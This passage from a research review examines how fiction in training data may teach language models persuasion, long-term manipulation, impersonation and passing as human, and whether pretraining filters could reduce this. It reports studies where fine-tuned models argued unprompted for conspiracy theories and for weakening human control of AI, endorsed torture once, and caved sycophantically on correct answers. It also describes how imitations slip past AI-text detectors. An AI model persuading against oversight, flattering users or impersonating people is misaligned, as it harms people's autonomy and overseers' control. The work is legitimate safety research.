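Chang, Ho and colleagues used the same collection of arguments in *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) to study propensity, or what a model does unasked. They removed the 280 arguments written to be deceptive and trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on the rest, which were all about harmless topics. They then gave Qwen no instruction to persuade, simulated users who said they did not believe a claim, and had another language model judge whether Qwen's first reply tried to convince them.

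The share of replies that tried to persuade the user rose from 23% to 59% for conspiracy theories, from 59% to 72% for harmless matters of opinion, and from 25% to 33% for claims that would undermine human control of AI. It hardly changed for controversial political topics. It rose from 0% to 4% for plainly harmful claims, and in one reply the model suggested that kidnapping and torture might sometimes be necessary.

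These figures count attempts to persuade. No human participants read the replies, so the increase from 23% to 59% does not show that the model became better at convincing people of conspiracy theories. The original model usually gave both sides of a question, while the trained one often chose a side, so training may have made the model more one-sided without teaching it how to change people's minds. The test also did not count attempts to argue against a claim, so it missed some persuasion.

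Another part of the study bears on whether models persuade by playing a character. Chang and colleagues used persona vectors, the internal directions that correspond to traits, to make the original model more evil or sycophantic. This did not reliably make it try to persuade more often, but fine-tuning it on malicious answers did. The fine-tuned model argued for 70% of the conspiracy theories and 82% of the plainly harmful claims, but for only 6% of the true and harmless ones, down from 91%. A villainous character can therefore change which beliefs a model promotes, but strengthening that character with persona vectors was not enough to make the model argue for them.

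Neither fine-tuning experiment included a model trained on the same amount of drama, though adding one would be fairly cheap. Researchers could train copies of a small model on written arguments, on scenes from plays in which one character persuades another, and on neutral prose, then measure how far each copy moves readers' opinions. Detecting a difference of 0.30 standard deviations between two copies would usually take about 175 readers per copy, and detecting half that difference would take about 700. The results would show what each genre can add to a model after pretraining, which would also help predict how long any effect of filtering would last.

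### A forum where people record what changed their minds

Fiction can show both a persuasive message and its effect, as in Elkins's example of Darcy's letter. Real discussions on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, can also show both. A user posts an opinion and invites others to challenge it. If a reply changes the user's mind, the user awards it a "delta" and usually explains why. A model trained on these threads can learn from the argument, the response and the explanation.

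The forum is large enough to matter as training data. One collection, covering January 2013 to August 2015, contains about a million comments and 11,643 deltas after cleaning. At an average of 99 words per comment, that is roughly 100 million words, or a tenth the size of BookCorpus. Some training corpora include Reddit threads, but this does not show how much any model has learned from this forum.

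Models do not simply copy the forum's most successful writers. Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, had three older models reply to posts from the forum and compared the replies with human comments that had earned a delta. These comments were more likely than other human comments to offer knowledge or point to something the two people had in common. The models did both less often than the successful commenters, and nearly all their replies expressed trust in the user, often with phrases such as "I understand your perspective".

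Crowd workers compared 100 pairs of replies and judged the one by GPT-3.5 more likely to change the poster's mind in 83 cases. They were guessing about somebody else's opinion, so this is much weaker evidence of persuasion than a change in their own would be. Dönmez and Falenska suggest that training on human preferences gave the models their style, which would explain why the models sound much more agreeable than the forum's users. However, the researchers did not compare models before and after such training.

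The forum also provides evidence that stories persuade people. For *ARGUS* (2026), Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues had seven students label 620 posts and comments for how much they resembled stories, then trained classifiers on the labels and ran the classifiers on 963,253 comments. A comment one standard deviation more story-like had 57% higher odds of earning a delta, after controlling for its length and differences between users. There was only about one delta for every 87 comments, so most story-like comments still failed to change the poster's mind.

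The researchers also estimated the effect of separate narrative features:

| Feature, one standard deviation higher | Change in the odds of a delta |
|---|---|
| Curiosity about what happened earlier | +82% |
| Suspense about what will happen next | +16% |
| Events in a clear order | +6% |
| Characters who drive the action | +3% |
| Surprise | −11% |

Novelists do use curiosity and suspense, but the presence of characters, which is central to most arguments for the value of fiction, made very little difference. Most of the stories on the forum are also not fiction. In one example from the paper, someone calls "be yourself" useless advice, and a user earns a delta by describing how they used to put on an act on dates until several people gave them that same advice. A model could learn from a forum how to persuade with stories like this, without reading a novel.

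The study can't show that the stories caused the deltas. The researchers did not control for topic, and people may tell more stories about personal subjects, where posters may also be easier to persuade. Two earlier studies of the forum, one by some of the same researchers, found weaker links or none. Nabhani and colleagues attribute their different result partly to measuring how story-like a comment is, instead of sorting comments into stories and non-stories.

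### Stories written with or by a model

*Does the Story Matter?* (2025) describes a well-known theory that stories should persuade people because readers who are absorbed in a story and identify with its characters are less inclined to argue with its message. The paper cites research by Slater and Rouner in which stories were more persuasive than factual arguments, especially for people who initially disagreed. This seems to conflict with the storytelling result of Hackenburg and colleagues, but an anecdote that a chatbot inserts into a debate is unlikely to absorb anyone the way a complete story can.

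Models can write persuasive stories of this kind. *Can AI tell good stories?* (Chu and Liu, 2024) reports three preregistered experiments comparing stories by ChatGPT with human ones from earlier research and health campaigns. ChatGPT's stories were often as persuasive as the human ones, and readers generally argued against them less. However, the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) reports that ChatGPT's stories were less absorbing, and that people rated any story lower if they believed an AI had written it. Today's models are much stronger than the one in these experiments.

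In a more recent study, *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that asks people about their lives and then helps them write about how a political problem might affect them. In one experiment with 1,007 people, the main group wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to research training. In another with 894 people, the main group wrote about a cyberattack on satellites. The researchers compared these participants with people who read an expert-written story on the same issue, and with people who used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

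In both experiments, writing the personal story made the problem feel much closer to people's own lives, but its effect on their political views varied. For satellites, it increased support for protective measures by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the expert's story and 0.67 compared with unrelated writing. For science funding, the increases were 0.16 and 0.10, and the 0.10 increase was not statistically significant. People who knew little about science funding changed their views more, which may help explain the difference, although the researchers also changed the survey questions between experiments.

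This is good evidence that stories written with AI can persuade people, but there are two reasons not to credit the effect to fiction in the training data. Being absorbed in the story explained little of the effect once the researchers accounted for how close the problem felt. Ashkinaze and colleagues also told the model not to write thoughts or feelings for the participants, so it mostly supplied concrete details and consequences while the participants supplied the emotion. The experiment so did not test the skill Elkins expects fiction to teach, which is connecting what people feel to what they do. It also had no group that read a factual argument.

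People can overestimate how persuasive stories are. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people who debated with a model were more likely to rate its personal stories as persuasive than its other strategies. But among those who eventually changed their minds, the change most often came after the model encouraged them to consider real organisations or sources. Stories may improve relationships between people more than they change opinions. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), readers of AI-written stories reported more respect for and trust in people with other views when the stories focused on experiences instead of opinions. Some readers were upset to learn that an AI had written the stories.

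### Manipulation over a long relationship

None of the persuasion experiments above tested manipulation by a chatbot that someone talks to every day for a year. This is very different from political persuasion in a nine-minute conversation. It requires a consistent character, a memory of what the person fears and wants, and a sense of when to comfort them and when to apply pressure. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up a month later, but they measured how long the effect of a conversation lasted, not the effect of further conversations.

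Fiction could matter more for this kind of manipulation. Unlike a forum debate about the minimum wage, a novel can show one character gaining control over another across several years, including the early kindness, the growing isolation from friends and the victim's private doubts. Memoirs and advice forums do describe controlling relationships, but usually from the victim's side and in hindsight, while a novel may also give the manipulator's thoughts as events unfold. But if models still can't control emotion across a long story, as Elkins believes, they may also have difficulty managing somebody's emotions for months.

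Evidence about ordinary conversations is only indirectly relevant. For *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra simulated thousands of conversations between five models and users who wanted information or advice. Even when not told to persuade, the models used at least one persuasive technique in almost every reply. They appealed to logic in 69% of replies, compared with 23% of popular human comments on the same Reddit posts. Human commenters relied more on negative emotions and personal experience.

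When the subject was mental health, the models offered encouragement in 53% of replies, compared with 20% overall, and more often complimented the user or presented themselves as an ally. A distressed person normally needs this kind of support, and Poungpeth and colleagues did not test whether it changed anyone's beliefs. But the difference shows that a model's preference for logical argument in political conversations is a poor guide to how it would influence someone seeking support. The models could have learned this warmth from novels, from advice forums or from post-training that rewards supportive answers.

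Researchers would have to follow people for weeks to find out whether fiction matters here. They could further train one copy of a model on novels about close relationships and another on the same amount of advice and counselling text, then have each copy help people with a harmless goal, such as taking a daily walk. If people became more attached to the first copy or followed its suggestions for longer, that would be evidence that models learn a kind of influence from fiction that does not show up in short political conversations.

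## Where impersonation and voice mimicry come from

Playing a known character, writing like a known author, writing like a private individual and passing as human are separate tasks. There is strong evidence that language models learn to play known characters from fiction, but only weak evidence that fiction teaches them to write like a private individual or pass as human, which are the skills a fraudster would usually need.

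### Playing a known character

In *CoSER*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on dialogue from 771 books from a Goodreads list of the best books ever. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to extract 29,798 conversations, including the characters' actions and private thoughts, and to build profiles of 17,966 characters. They trained the models to produce each character's lines from the scene, the profile and what the other characters had said.

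In the test, a model played every character in a scene it had not trained on. GPT-4o compared the result with the original and deducted points for flaws, such as behaving out of character. Three people also rated a smaller sample.

| Model | GPT-4o's score (out of 100) | Human rating (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 53.0 | 3.6 |
| The same, trained on book dialogue | 56.5 | 4.6 |
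| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 55.5 | Not rated |
| The same, trained on book dialogue | 59.1 | 6.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.2 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o | 60.0 | 5.0 |

Half of the test scenes came from books left out of this training, and the results on those scenes were similar. The models had therefore learned more than facts about particular characters, although Llama's pretraining data probably included many of these famous books.

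The gains are good evidence that training on book dialogue improves role-play, but not that it works better than training on other dialogue. Testing that would require a model trained on the same number of interviews or chat logs. The closest comparison is with Higgs, a Llama model trained on machine-written dialogue, which scored 54.7, slightly below Llama 3.1. Higgs started from an older version of Llama, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect of the dialogue.

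Elkins argues that novels are valuable because they show what people think alongside what they say, and one result modestly supports this. When the researchers left the characters' thoughts out of the training data, the larger model's score fell from 59.1 to 56.0, close to Llama's 55.5. But the test required models to write thoughts, so a model that had not practiced this was bound to do worse. In a version of the test without thoughts, leaving them out of training removed 2.0 points of the larger model's 4.2-point gain, but only 0.3 points of the smaller model's 2.7-point gain. Claude had also inferred some of the thoughts from context, so novelists did not write all of them.

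Several projects in 2026 built on this work. *OSPD* (2026) uses 8,932 of the same characters to train models to stay in character. *ACTOR* (2026) trains a model to prefer behaviour that fits a literary character's development over time. It reports a better overall score on the *CoSER* test without any *CoSER* training data, but the gains were uneven across the four parts of the score. Scores from different studies are not comparable. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) gives an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on *CoSER* 47.6 points, about nine fewer than the original study did.

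The evidence about film and television scripts is less direct. *Thinking in Character* (Tang, Chen et al., 2025) used RoleBench, a dataset of 168,093 role-play examples. Its makers generated the examples from profiles of 95 characters, which they based on 940 scripts, so a model trained on RoleBench learns only indirectly from the scripts. An 8-billion-parameter Llama trained this way averaged 3.19 on a role-play test. It averaged 3.69 when it also learned from a reasoning model's examples to reason in character before answering. Both versions used RoleBench, so the improvement doesn't show what the scripts contributed.

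### Assistants as villains

Later training may make a model worse at playing some characters. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested leading models on characters at four moral levels, from paragons to pure villains. The models' portrayals became less faithful as the characters became less moral. Models had most trouble with traits such as "deceitful" and "manipulative", and often replaced subtle malice with open aggression. The paper attributes this to a conflict between safety training and such roles. That is plausible, but subtle manipulation may also be harder to write than open aggression. Researchers could test the two explanations by giving the same villains to a base model and to the assistant built from it.

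Training in reasoning seems to have a similar drawback. *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (Feng, Dou and Kong, 2025) compared 24 models on six role-play benchmarks. Asking a model to reason step by step tended to lower its performance on four of them, and models trained to reason generally did poorly. The researchers suggest that reasoning draws attention away from the role and makes the language more formal. Tang and colleagues' model improved when it reasoned as the character, which suggests that the problem is the style of reasoning. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may not have this problem.

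*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* starts from a base model, the 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3, to avoid an assistant's habits of honesty and directness. It trains the model on about 6,000 public-domain books from Project Gutenberg. Other models first summarised each book's plot, chapters and scenes. Ministral then learned to expand a short request into a plan made of such summaries, and the plan into the original human prose.

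The developers tested the model on first chapters it wrote for 360 new requests. It beat GPT-5.5 on all seven measures of storytelling and Claude Opus 4.8 on four. One of its largest advantages was in withholding information. It left important questions open at the end of 32% of its chapters, compared with less than 8% for each rival.

This fits the idea that assistant training suppresses a skill fiction needs. But the rival models were assistants and also had not been trained specifically to write books, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. The measures also concern what a writer hides from the reader, not how well one character deceives another. The base model had some assistant habits too. After its training on books, it still solved about half of a set of school mathematics problems, which the developers take as a sign that its earlier training had included instructions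 and answers. They plan to try an older base model or build their own.

### Writing like a known author

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared two ways of teaching a model an author's style. They chose 50 award-winning writers, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, and asked 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate them in passages of up to 450 words. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions as the humans: 20 sample excerpts, a description of the style and an outline of the content.

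For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's complete works. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each, and trained the copy to reproduce each excerpt from its description. They excluded the passages requested in the test.

Readers then saw a human imitation and a machine imitation, without knowing which was which. When judging style, they also saw the author's own passage. The table shows how often they chose the machine imitation. The figures for prompting are calculated from the published odds ratios.

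| Readers and question | Prompting alone | Fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, closer in style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers, better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closer in style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, better written | 57% | 70% |

Among trained writers, the models lost clearly before fine-tuning and won clearly after it. The models had probably already trained on many of these books, since pirated collections were common in training data, but prompting did not produce a convincing imitation. A model may therefore need later training focused on one author, even if its earlier training included that author's novels. The fine-tuned models' passages shared little wording with the originals, so their success did not come from copying.

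The study compared the model's writing with a skilled imitator's, not the author's. A reader who prefers the model's imitation of Rushdie to a student's might still be able to tell it from Rushdie's own writing. General readers agreed with each other only slightly, so their judgments are weaker evidence than those of the trained writers. For authors who write in other languages, such as Han Kang, the researchers used English versions by a single translator, so a model may have learned the translator's voice as much as the author's.

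The fine-tuning costs imply that the authors' collected works ranged from about 0.9 million to 11 million tokens, but models trained on the smaller collections did as well as the rest. This suggests that a model needs perhaps a few books of an author's text and gains little from more. It's also consistent with fine-tuning mainly drawing out a style the model had learned in pretraining.

### Writing like a private individual

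Most people have not published a novel, so an imitator usually has only a few samples of their writing to put in a prompt. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested how well models could imitate people from such samples, using about 400 writers of news articles, Enron emails, Reddit posts and blogs. Each model received five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by that person, and was asked to write the full text. The researchers then used software to check whether the imitation and the original appeared to be by the same person.

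| Kind of text | Judged to be by the same person, no samples | With five samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 93–94% | 95–97% |
| Emails | 85–86% | 96–97% |
| Reddit posts | 49–57% | 50–66% |
| Blogs | 8–10% | 17–21% |

The results without samples cast doubt on the researchers' conclusion that models imitate people better in structured writing than in informal writing. A model given no samples of a journalist's work still passed as that journalist more than nine times in ten, so the software judging authorship must have been responding largely to the subject or to the conventions of news. Samples raised the rate by only a few points. Emails are better evidence of real imitation, because on a second test, which picks the most likely authors from a list, samples roughly doubled the success rate, from about 28% to about 60%. Increasing the number of samples from two to ten hardly helped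 on any measure.

The problem persists in newer models. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (November 2026), Gupta and Ishihara tested six models on 100 Amazon reviewers, chosen because each wrote in a consistent style. They gave a model three reviews by one person and had it write a fourth about a different type of product. An imitation succeeded if software rated it close enough to the person's real reviews to count as the same author's work.

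Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%. DeepSeek 3.2 and two versions of GPT-5.2 never succeeded. Gemini's lead came mostly from copying. Its reviews repeated about 700 sentences word for word under each of two prompts, while the reviewers' own texts had 58 sentences in common. Telling it not to copy made little difference. The other models repeated the reviewers' favourite phrases less than the reviewers did, so they missed part of what makes a person's writing recognisable.

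*Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) likewise found that established forensic methods can still detect prompted imitations. More determined attackers may do better. Gupta and Ishihara cite Alperin and colleagues, whose strategic attacks on such software succeeded up to 78% of the time. They also cite studies in which human readers failed to notice imitations. An imitation that forensic software would detect can still do harm, because a fraudster only needs to fool a hurried colleague.

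### One person's text or one genre

These studies suggest that text by the person being imitated matters most. The novelists' models trained on hundreds of times more of their target's writing than the three reviews given to the models in the Amazon test. Consistent writing also helps, as five of the six models in that test came significantly closer to reviewers whose reviews resembled each other.

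Genre may still matter, because the successful and unsuccessful imitations differ in several ways. The novelists had large bodies of work and distinctive styles, and the models imitating them were fine-tuned on their books, while the reviewers' texts were short and the models relied on a prompt. Wang, Tripto and colleagues also note that their samples and imitations always belonged to the same genre, because they lacked collections of one person's writing in several genres.

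Some novelists also left large collections of other writing. Virginia Woolf, for example, left essays, diaries and thousands of letters. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on her novels and another on an equal amount of her letters, then ask both to write new letters. If the copy trained on novels did nearly as well, fiction would be a good source of a person's voice in general. If it did much worse, a model would need examples of the same kind of writing, and novels would be little help in forging anyone's letters.

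### Tracing a style to its source

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, developed a way to find the training passages behind a generated text, including its style. It reverses the usual question. Instead of asking how each training passage affected the output, it asks how training on the output would affect each passage:

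1. Make two copies of the model.
2. Train one copy for ten steps to make the generated text more likely (gradient descent), and the other for ten steps to make it less likely (gradient ascent). A penalty limits changes to parameters that matter for the rest of the corpus.
3. Measure the loss of every training passage under both copies, and rank the passages by the difference.

If θ₋ stands for the parameters after descent and θ₊ for those after ascent, the score of a passage x for a generated text x̂ is

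$$S(x,\hat{x}) = \left|\,L(x,\theta_-) - L(x,\theta_+)\,\right|$$

The reversal makes sense because, under the standard influence formula, training on the output affects a passage as much as training on the passage affects the output, for small changes. However, taking the score's absolute value discards the direction, so a passage that made the output less likely can rank as high as one that made it more likely.

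The researchers trained small models from scratch, one on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia and one on 2 million tokens of books from Project Gutenberg. To test a ranking, they trained the model for one more step on the highest-ranked passages and measured how much the probability of the generated text changed. A larger change means the passages are more closely connected to the generated text. The table gives the average percentage change for the Gutenberg model.

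| How the passages were chosen | Top passage only | Top 20 passages |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43 | 43 |
| Keyword search | 76 | 104 |
| TrackStar | 62 | 61 |
| Similarity of meaning | 128 | 259 |
| Ascent and descent | 98 | 471 |

The new method was best with 20 passages but not with one, which Berdoz and colleagues take as a sign that a style comes from many passages. They also removed up to 100 of the method's top passages for each of four generated texts and retrained the model. This made the texts harder to predict than when they removed passages chosen by the other methods. Retraining is the more convincing test, but they tried it on only four texts.

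The paper's main example begins with a sentence from Edward P. Roe's Civil War novel *His Sombre Rivals*. The model continued with a confused first-person account of a battle, which the method traced to another battle scene in the same novel. The method found the right book, but the two passages share a subject as well as a style, and choosing passages by similarity of meaning led to the same novel. The example therefore doesn't show that the method detects style separately from topic, which a study of genre would need.

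Each query requires two passes over the whole corpus, which is impractical for a large commercial model. The method also scores passages one at a time, so it would miss effects that depend on many novels together.

### Passing as human

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had people message a human and a model for five minutes and then decide which was which. Participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang, but only 36% of the time when it was given a basic instruction.

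Both figures come from the same trained model, so the difference between them reflects how well the instructions brought out an ability it already had. That ability could come from novels about awkward teenagers, but forums and chat logs contain far more of the typing habits the character needed.

Developers who train models to simulate people use both fiction and real communication. The datasets listed in *OdysSim* (2026) include conversations with chatbots, recorded telephone calls, film dialogue, the sitcom *Friends* and the book conversations from *CoSER*. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) combines book dialogue with Bluesky posts, Telegram messages and Gutenberg novels. These choices show what developers expect to be useful, but comparing models trained with and without each source would give much stronger evidence of its effect.

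Training on novels may also help a model impersonate people by removing the habits that give machine writing away. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, a leading detector recognised as machine-written 97% of the passages written from a prompt but only 3% of those from models fine-tuned on an author's work, partly because the fine-tuned models used fewer clichés. Any large body of text by one person might have the same effect, but the researchers did not test this with text such as emails. A detector also judges text differently from a person, and writing a literary passage doesn't test whether a model can keep up a conversation.

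### Cloned speech

Speech cloning separates the general skill of mimicry from the particular voice more clearly than text does. VALL-E, a system that Microsoft announced in 2023, converts sound into a sequence of codes and learns to predict the next ones, much as a language model predicts words. Microsoft trained it on about 60,000 hours of English speech from some 7,000 people, which taught it how voices vary. It can then clone a new voice from a recording of about three seconds.

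Nearly all of VALL-E's training speech came from audiobooks, but much of that speech wasn't acted. The readers were volunteers, some of the books are nonfiction, and even novels contain a lot of plain narration. To isolate the effect of acting, researchers could train one system on performed dialogue, one on plain narration and one on ordinary conversation, with equal hours and numbers of speakers. They could then use each system to clone a person's voice in calm and frightened messages, and ask listeners who know that person whether the messages sound genuine. Acted speech seems most likely to help with the frightened messages, because people rarely sound frightened when they read aloud or chat.

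## Whether filtering fiction would reduce the risks

Developers can keep a model from learning many dangerous facts by removing the documents that contain them from the pretraining data. This has worked well for specialised biology and medicine, but no known study has filtered out fiction to make a model less persuasive or deceptive. Filtering fiction would probably work less well, because people persuade and deceive each other in every kind of text, and the filter would not remove most of that text.

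### How a filter works

The simplest filter is a *blocklist*, a list of words that mark a document as suspect. It takes little compute but makes many mistakes, because a word like "pathogen" appears both in papers on making viruses more infectious and in leaflets about washing vegetables. Developers therefore often add a *classifier*, a small model trained on labelled examples to estimate the probability that a document is unwanted, and remove every document that scores above a chosen threshold.

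In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter of this kind for biology text that could help someone make a weapon. They used a language model to compile a blocklist of terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. A classifier trained on some 198,000 documents could then check the rest. The whole process used less than 1% of the compute used to train the model.

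A blocklist would be of little use against fiction. Blocklists can pick out virology texts by their specialist terms, but novels mostly use ordinary words, and a list of typical plot words such as "murder" would also catch news articles. A fiction filter would therefore have to rely on a classifier. The classifier that Wettig and colleagues built for web pages has a label for creative writing but none for scripts.

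In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic compared six other ways to detect unwanted text, using text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One method compares an ordinary model with one specialised in the unwanted text. If the specialised model predicts a document much better, the document is probably unwanted. Roland and So have more or less built such a pair for fiction, since they trained one BERT model partly on novels and another only on Wikipedia. Their models might detect novels well, but they might also flag chat logs and personal blogs, which share many words with novels.

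The Anthropic experiment also showed that a filter can do well in testing but fail on real training data. A classifier based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at recognising harmful documents that a language model had written for the test. But when the researchers used it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on questions about weapons than a model trained without any filter. They suspect that the real documents were too different from the machine-written ones. A fiction classifier that recognises published novels could fail in the same way on fan fiction or role-play threads.

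Filters can also target single words. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained a classifier to mark the medical tokens in each document. In the sentence "The senator, who had a stroke in May, denied the report", such a filter could filter out only "had a stroke". They tried two versions. In *loss masking*, the model reads the marked words as context but is not trained to predict them. In *removal*, a placeholder replaces the marked words, so the model never reads them.

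This precision is less useful for fiction, because every word of a novel counts as fiction. But researchers could mask only the lines in which a character lies. Within fiction, the model would still read each lie and learn to predict how the victim reacts, but it would not be trained to produce the lie. Somebody would have to label the lies, which is much harder than labelling medical terms.

### The arithmetic of removing fiction

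Suppose a corpus contains a trillion tokens and 5% of them are fiction. A classifier catches 95% of the fiction and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. It removes 47.5 billion tokens of fiction and 19 billion tokens of other text. The 2.5 billion tokens of fiction it misses are equivalent to 25,000 novels of 100,000 tokens each, or about twice as much text as BookCorpus. The table adds a stricter threshold and a corpus with less fiction.

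| Share of fiction in the corpus | Fiction caught | Other text wrongly flagged | Fiction left | Other text discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 2% | 2.5 billion tokens (25,000 novels) | 19 billion tokens |
| 5% | 99% | 10% | 0.5 billion tokens (5,000 novels) | 95 billion tokens |
| 2% | 95% | 2% | 1 billion tokens (10,000 novels) | 19.6 billion tokens |

The last row is closest to the 1.9% share that Wettig and colleagues measured for creative writing on the web. In that row, more than half of what the filter removes is not fiction.

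Losing 19 billion tokens would not matter much in itself. Developers already discard far more to improve quality. According to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), the full DCLM pipeline keeps only 2.1% of the text it starts with, so a developer could replace the lost tokens from the discarded pool. The filter's errors would matter more. It would probably flag memoirs, personal blogs and narrative journalism, which resemble fiction in form, and miss novels written as letters or interviews. If the filtered model were less persuasive, researchers could not tell whether the missing novels or memoirs were responsible.

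Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold for removing text can compensate for a poor classifier, because it removes nearly all of the unwanted text and leaves some other text, which a large enough model can still learn from. But it also made their models worse at predicting ordinary text.

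### What filtering has achieved

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without the biology text. Their stricter filter, which used only the blocklist, removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did little better than chance on questions about biology relevant to weapons when they had to judge each answer separately. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

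The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of the missing kind of text, over 10,000 steps, but the models still resisted relearning it. Safeguards added in post-training usually fail within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many for a determined attacker, but they expect the main obstacle to be getting good training data. The biology dataset and its companion tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, according to their developers.

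Even if filtering removed persuasion and role-play as thoroughly as it removed virology, they would be much easier to restore because suitable text is readily available. Project Gutenberg gives away tens of thousands of books, and Dalmiere and colleagues made a small model more persuasive with an existing collection of written arguments.

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. To measure the effect of filtering, they asked how much computing an ordinary model would need to predict medical text equally badly:

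$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C_0(\ell)}$$

Here C is the computing spent on the filtered model, ℓ is that model's loss on medical text, and C₀(ℓ) is the computing an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss. For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30 when the filter removed whole documents and more than 7,000 when it removed single tokens. The model trained without medical tokens scored close to chance on two medical exams. Its scores fell slightly in biology but not in other subjects. One filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

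The 7,000-fold figure measures how inefficiently the filtered model learned medicine during its original training, not how hard it would be to teach it medicine afterward. The researchers tested that separately by retraining models on medical text until they matched an unfiltered one. The model trained without medical tokens needed 13 times as much text as a model that had learned medicine and then gone through *unlearning*, a procedure meant to erase knowledge after training. A model trained without medical documents needed only 1.5 times as much. A fiction filter would mostly remove whole documents, so the figures for document filtering are more relevant here.

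Filtering has had smaller effects in other settings. When Chen, Tucker and colleagues filtered out text about weapons, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over chance, even though it targeted exactly the knowledge that the questions test.

### Facts, skills and habits

Filtering has removed knowledge of biology from models, but it has not made models reliably less toxic. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from an earlier project that had filtered harmful text out of the training data, and found that these were not consistently harder to retrain for harmful purposes than unfiltered models. To explain the difference, they hypothesise that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small number of documents, but not for propensities, such as being toxic or going along with harmful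 requests, because a model needs no precise knowledge to behave that way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

Others are more optimistic about filtering. Chen, Tucker and colleagues suggest removing research papers that describe how an AI could deceive people or sabotage their work, which might make models less able and less inclined to do so. Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to text that shapes a model's character, including stories about misaligned AI. Neither group tested its idea. The proposal about research papers fits O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis fairly well, because a method for evading a monitor is specific knowledge that may appear in only a few documents.

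Persuasion is a skill rather than a fact or a propensity, and the success of a filter depends on how many kinds of text teach it. A model can learn from almost any genre that people are easier to persuade after a compliment, unlike knowledge of which mutation helps a virus spread through the air, which it cannot work out from unrelated text such as cookery blogs.

Suppose that in the trillion-token corpus, one in ten tokens of fiction belongs to a scene in which somebody persuades or misleads somebody else, compared with one in a hundred tokens of other text. Fiction then supplies 5 billion such tokens and other text 9.5 billion. Fiction makes up 5% of the corpus but 34% of the relevant text, so if influence followed these shares, its D would be nearly 7. But after the filter removes 95% of the fiction and 2% of the rest, the model still trains on about 9.6 billion relevant tokens, or two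 thirds of the original amount. Filtering would have a larger effect than this suggests only if fiction taught something the model could not learn from other text.

Related text can make up for what a filter removes, as an experiment with children's stories shows. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on two million machine-written stories, leaving out several topics, including "A Deadline or Time Limit". The filtered model predicted stories on that topic as well as an ordinary model did after 65% of its training, because it had learned most of what it needed from stories about other things. The experiment tested filtering by topic within a single genre, and the model had only 26 million parameters. In the same study, filtering out technical subjects such as virology had a greater effect on larger models, because they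 learned more that was specific to the subject. Whether the same would happen with fiction depends on how much of what models learn from novels can be learned only from novels.

A model can also learn a behaviour from data in which no single example shows it. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied the stage of Olmo 3's post-training that uses pairs of better and worse responses. During this stage, the rate at which the 7-billion-parameter model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected rose from 12% to 32%. The researchers searched about 260,000 pairs for examples of this behaviour and found only 11 in which a user corrected a fact, and none in which the assistant gave up a correct answer to please the user.

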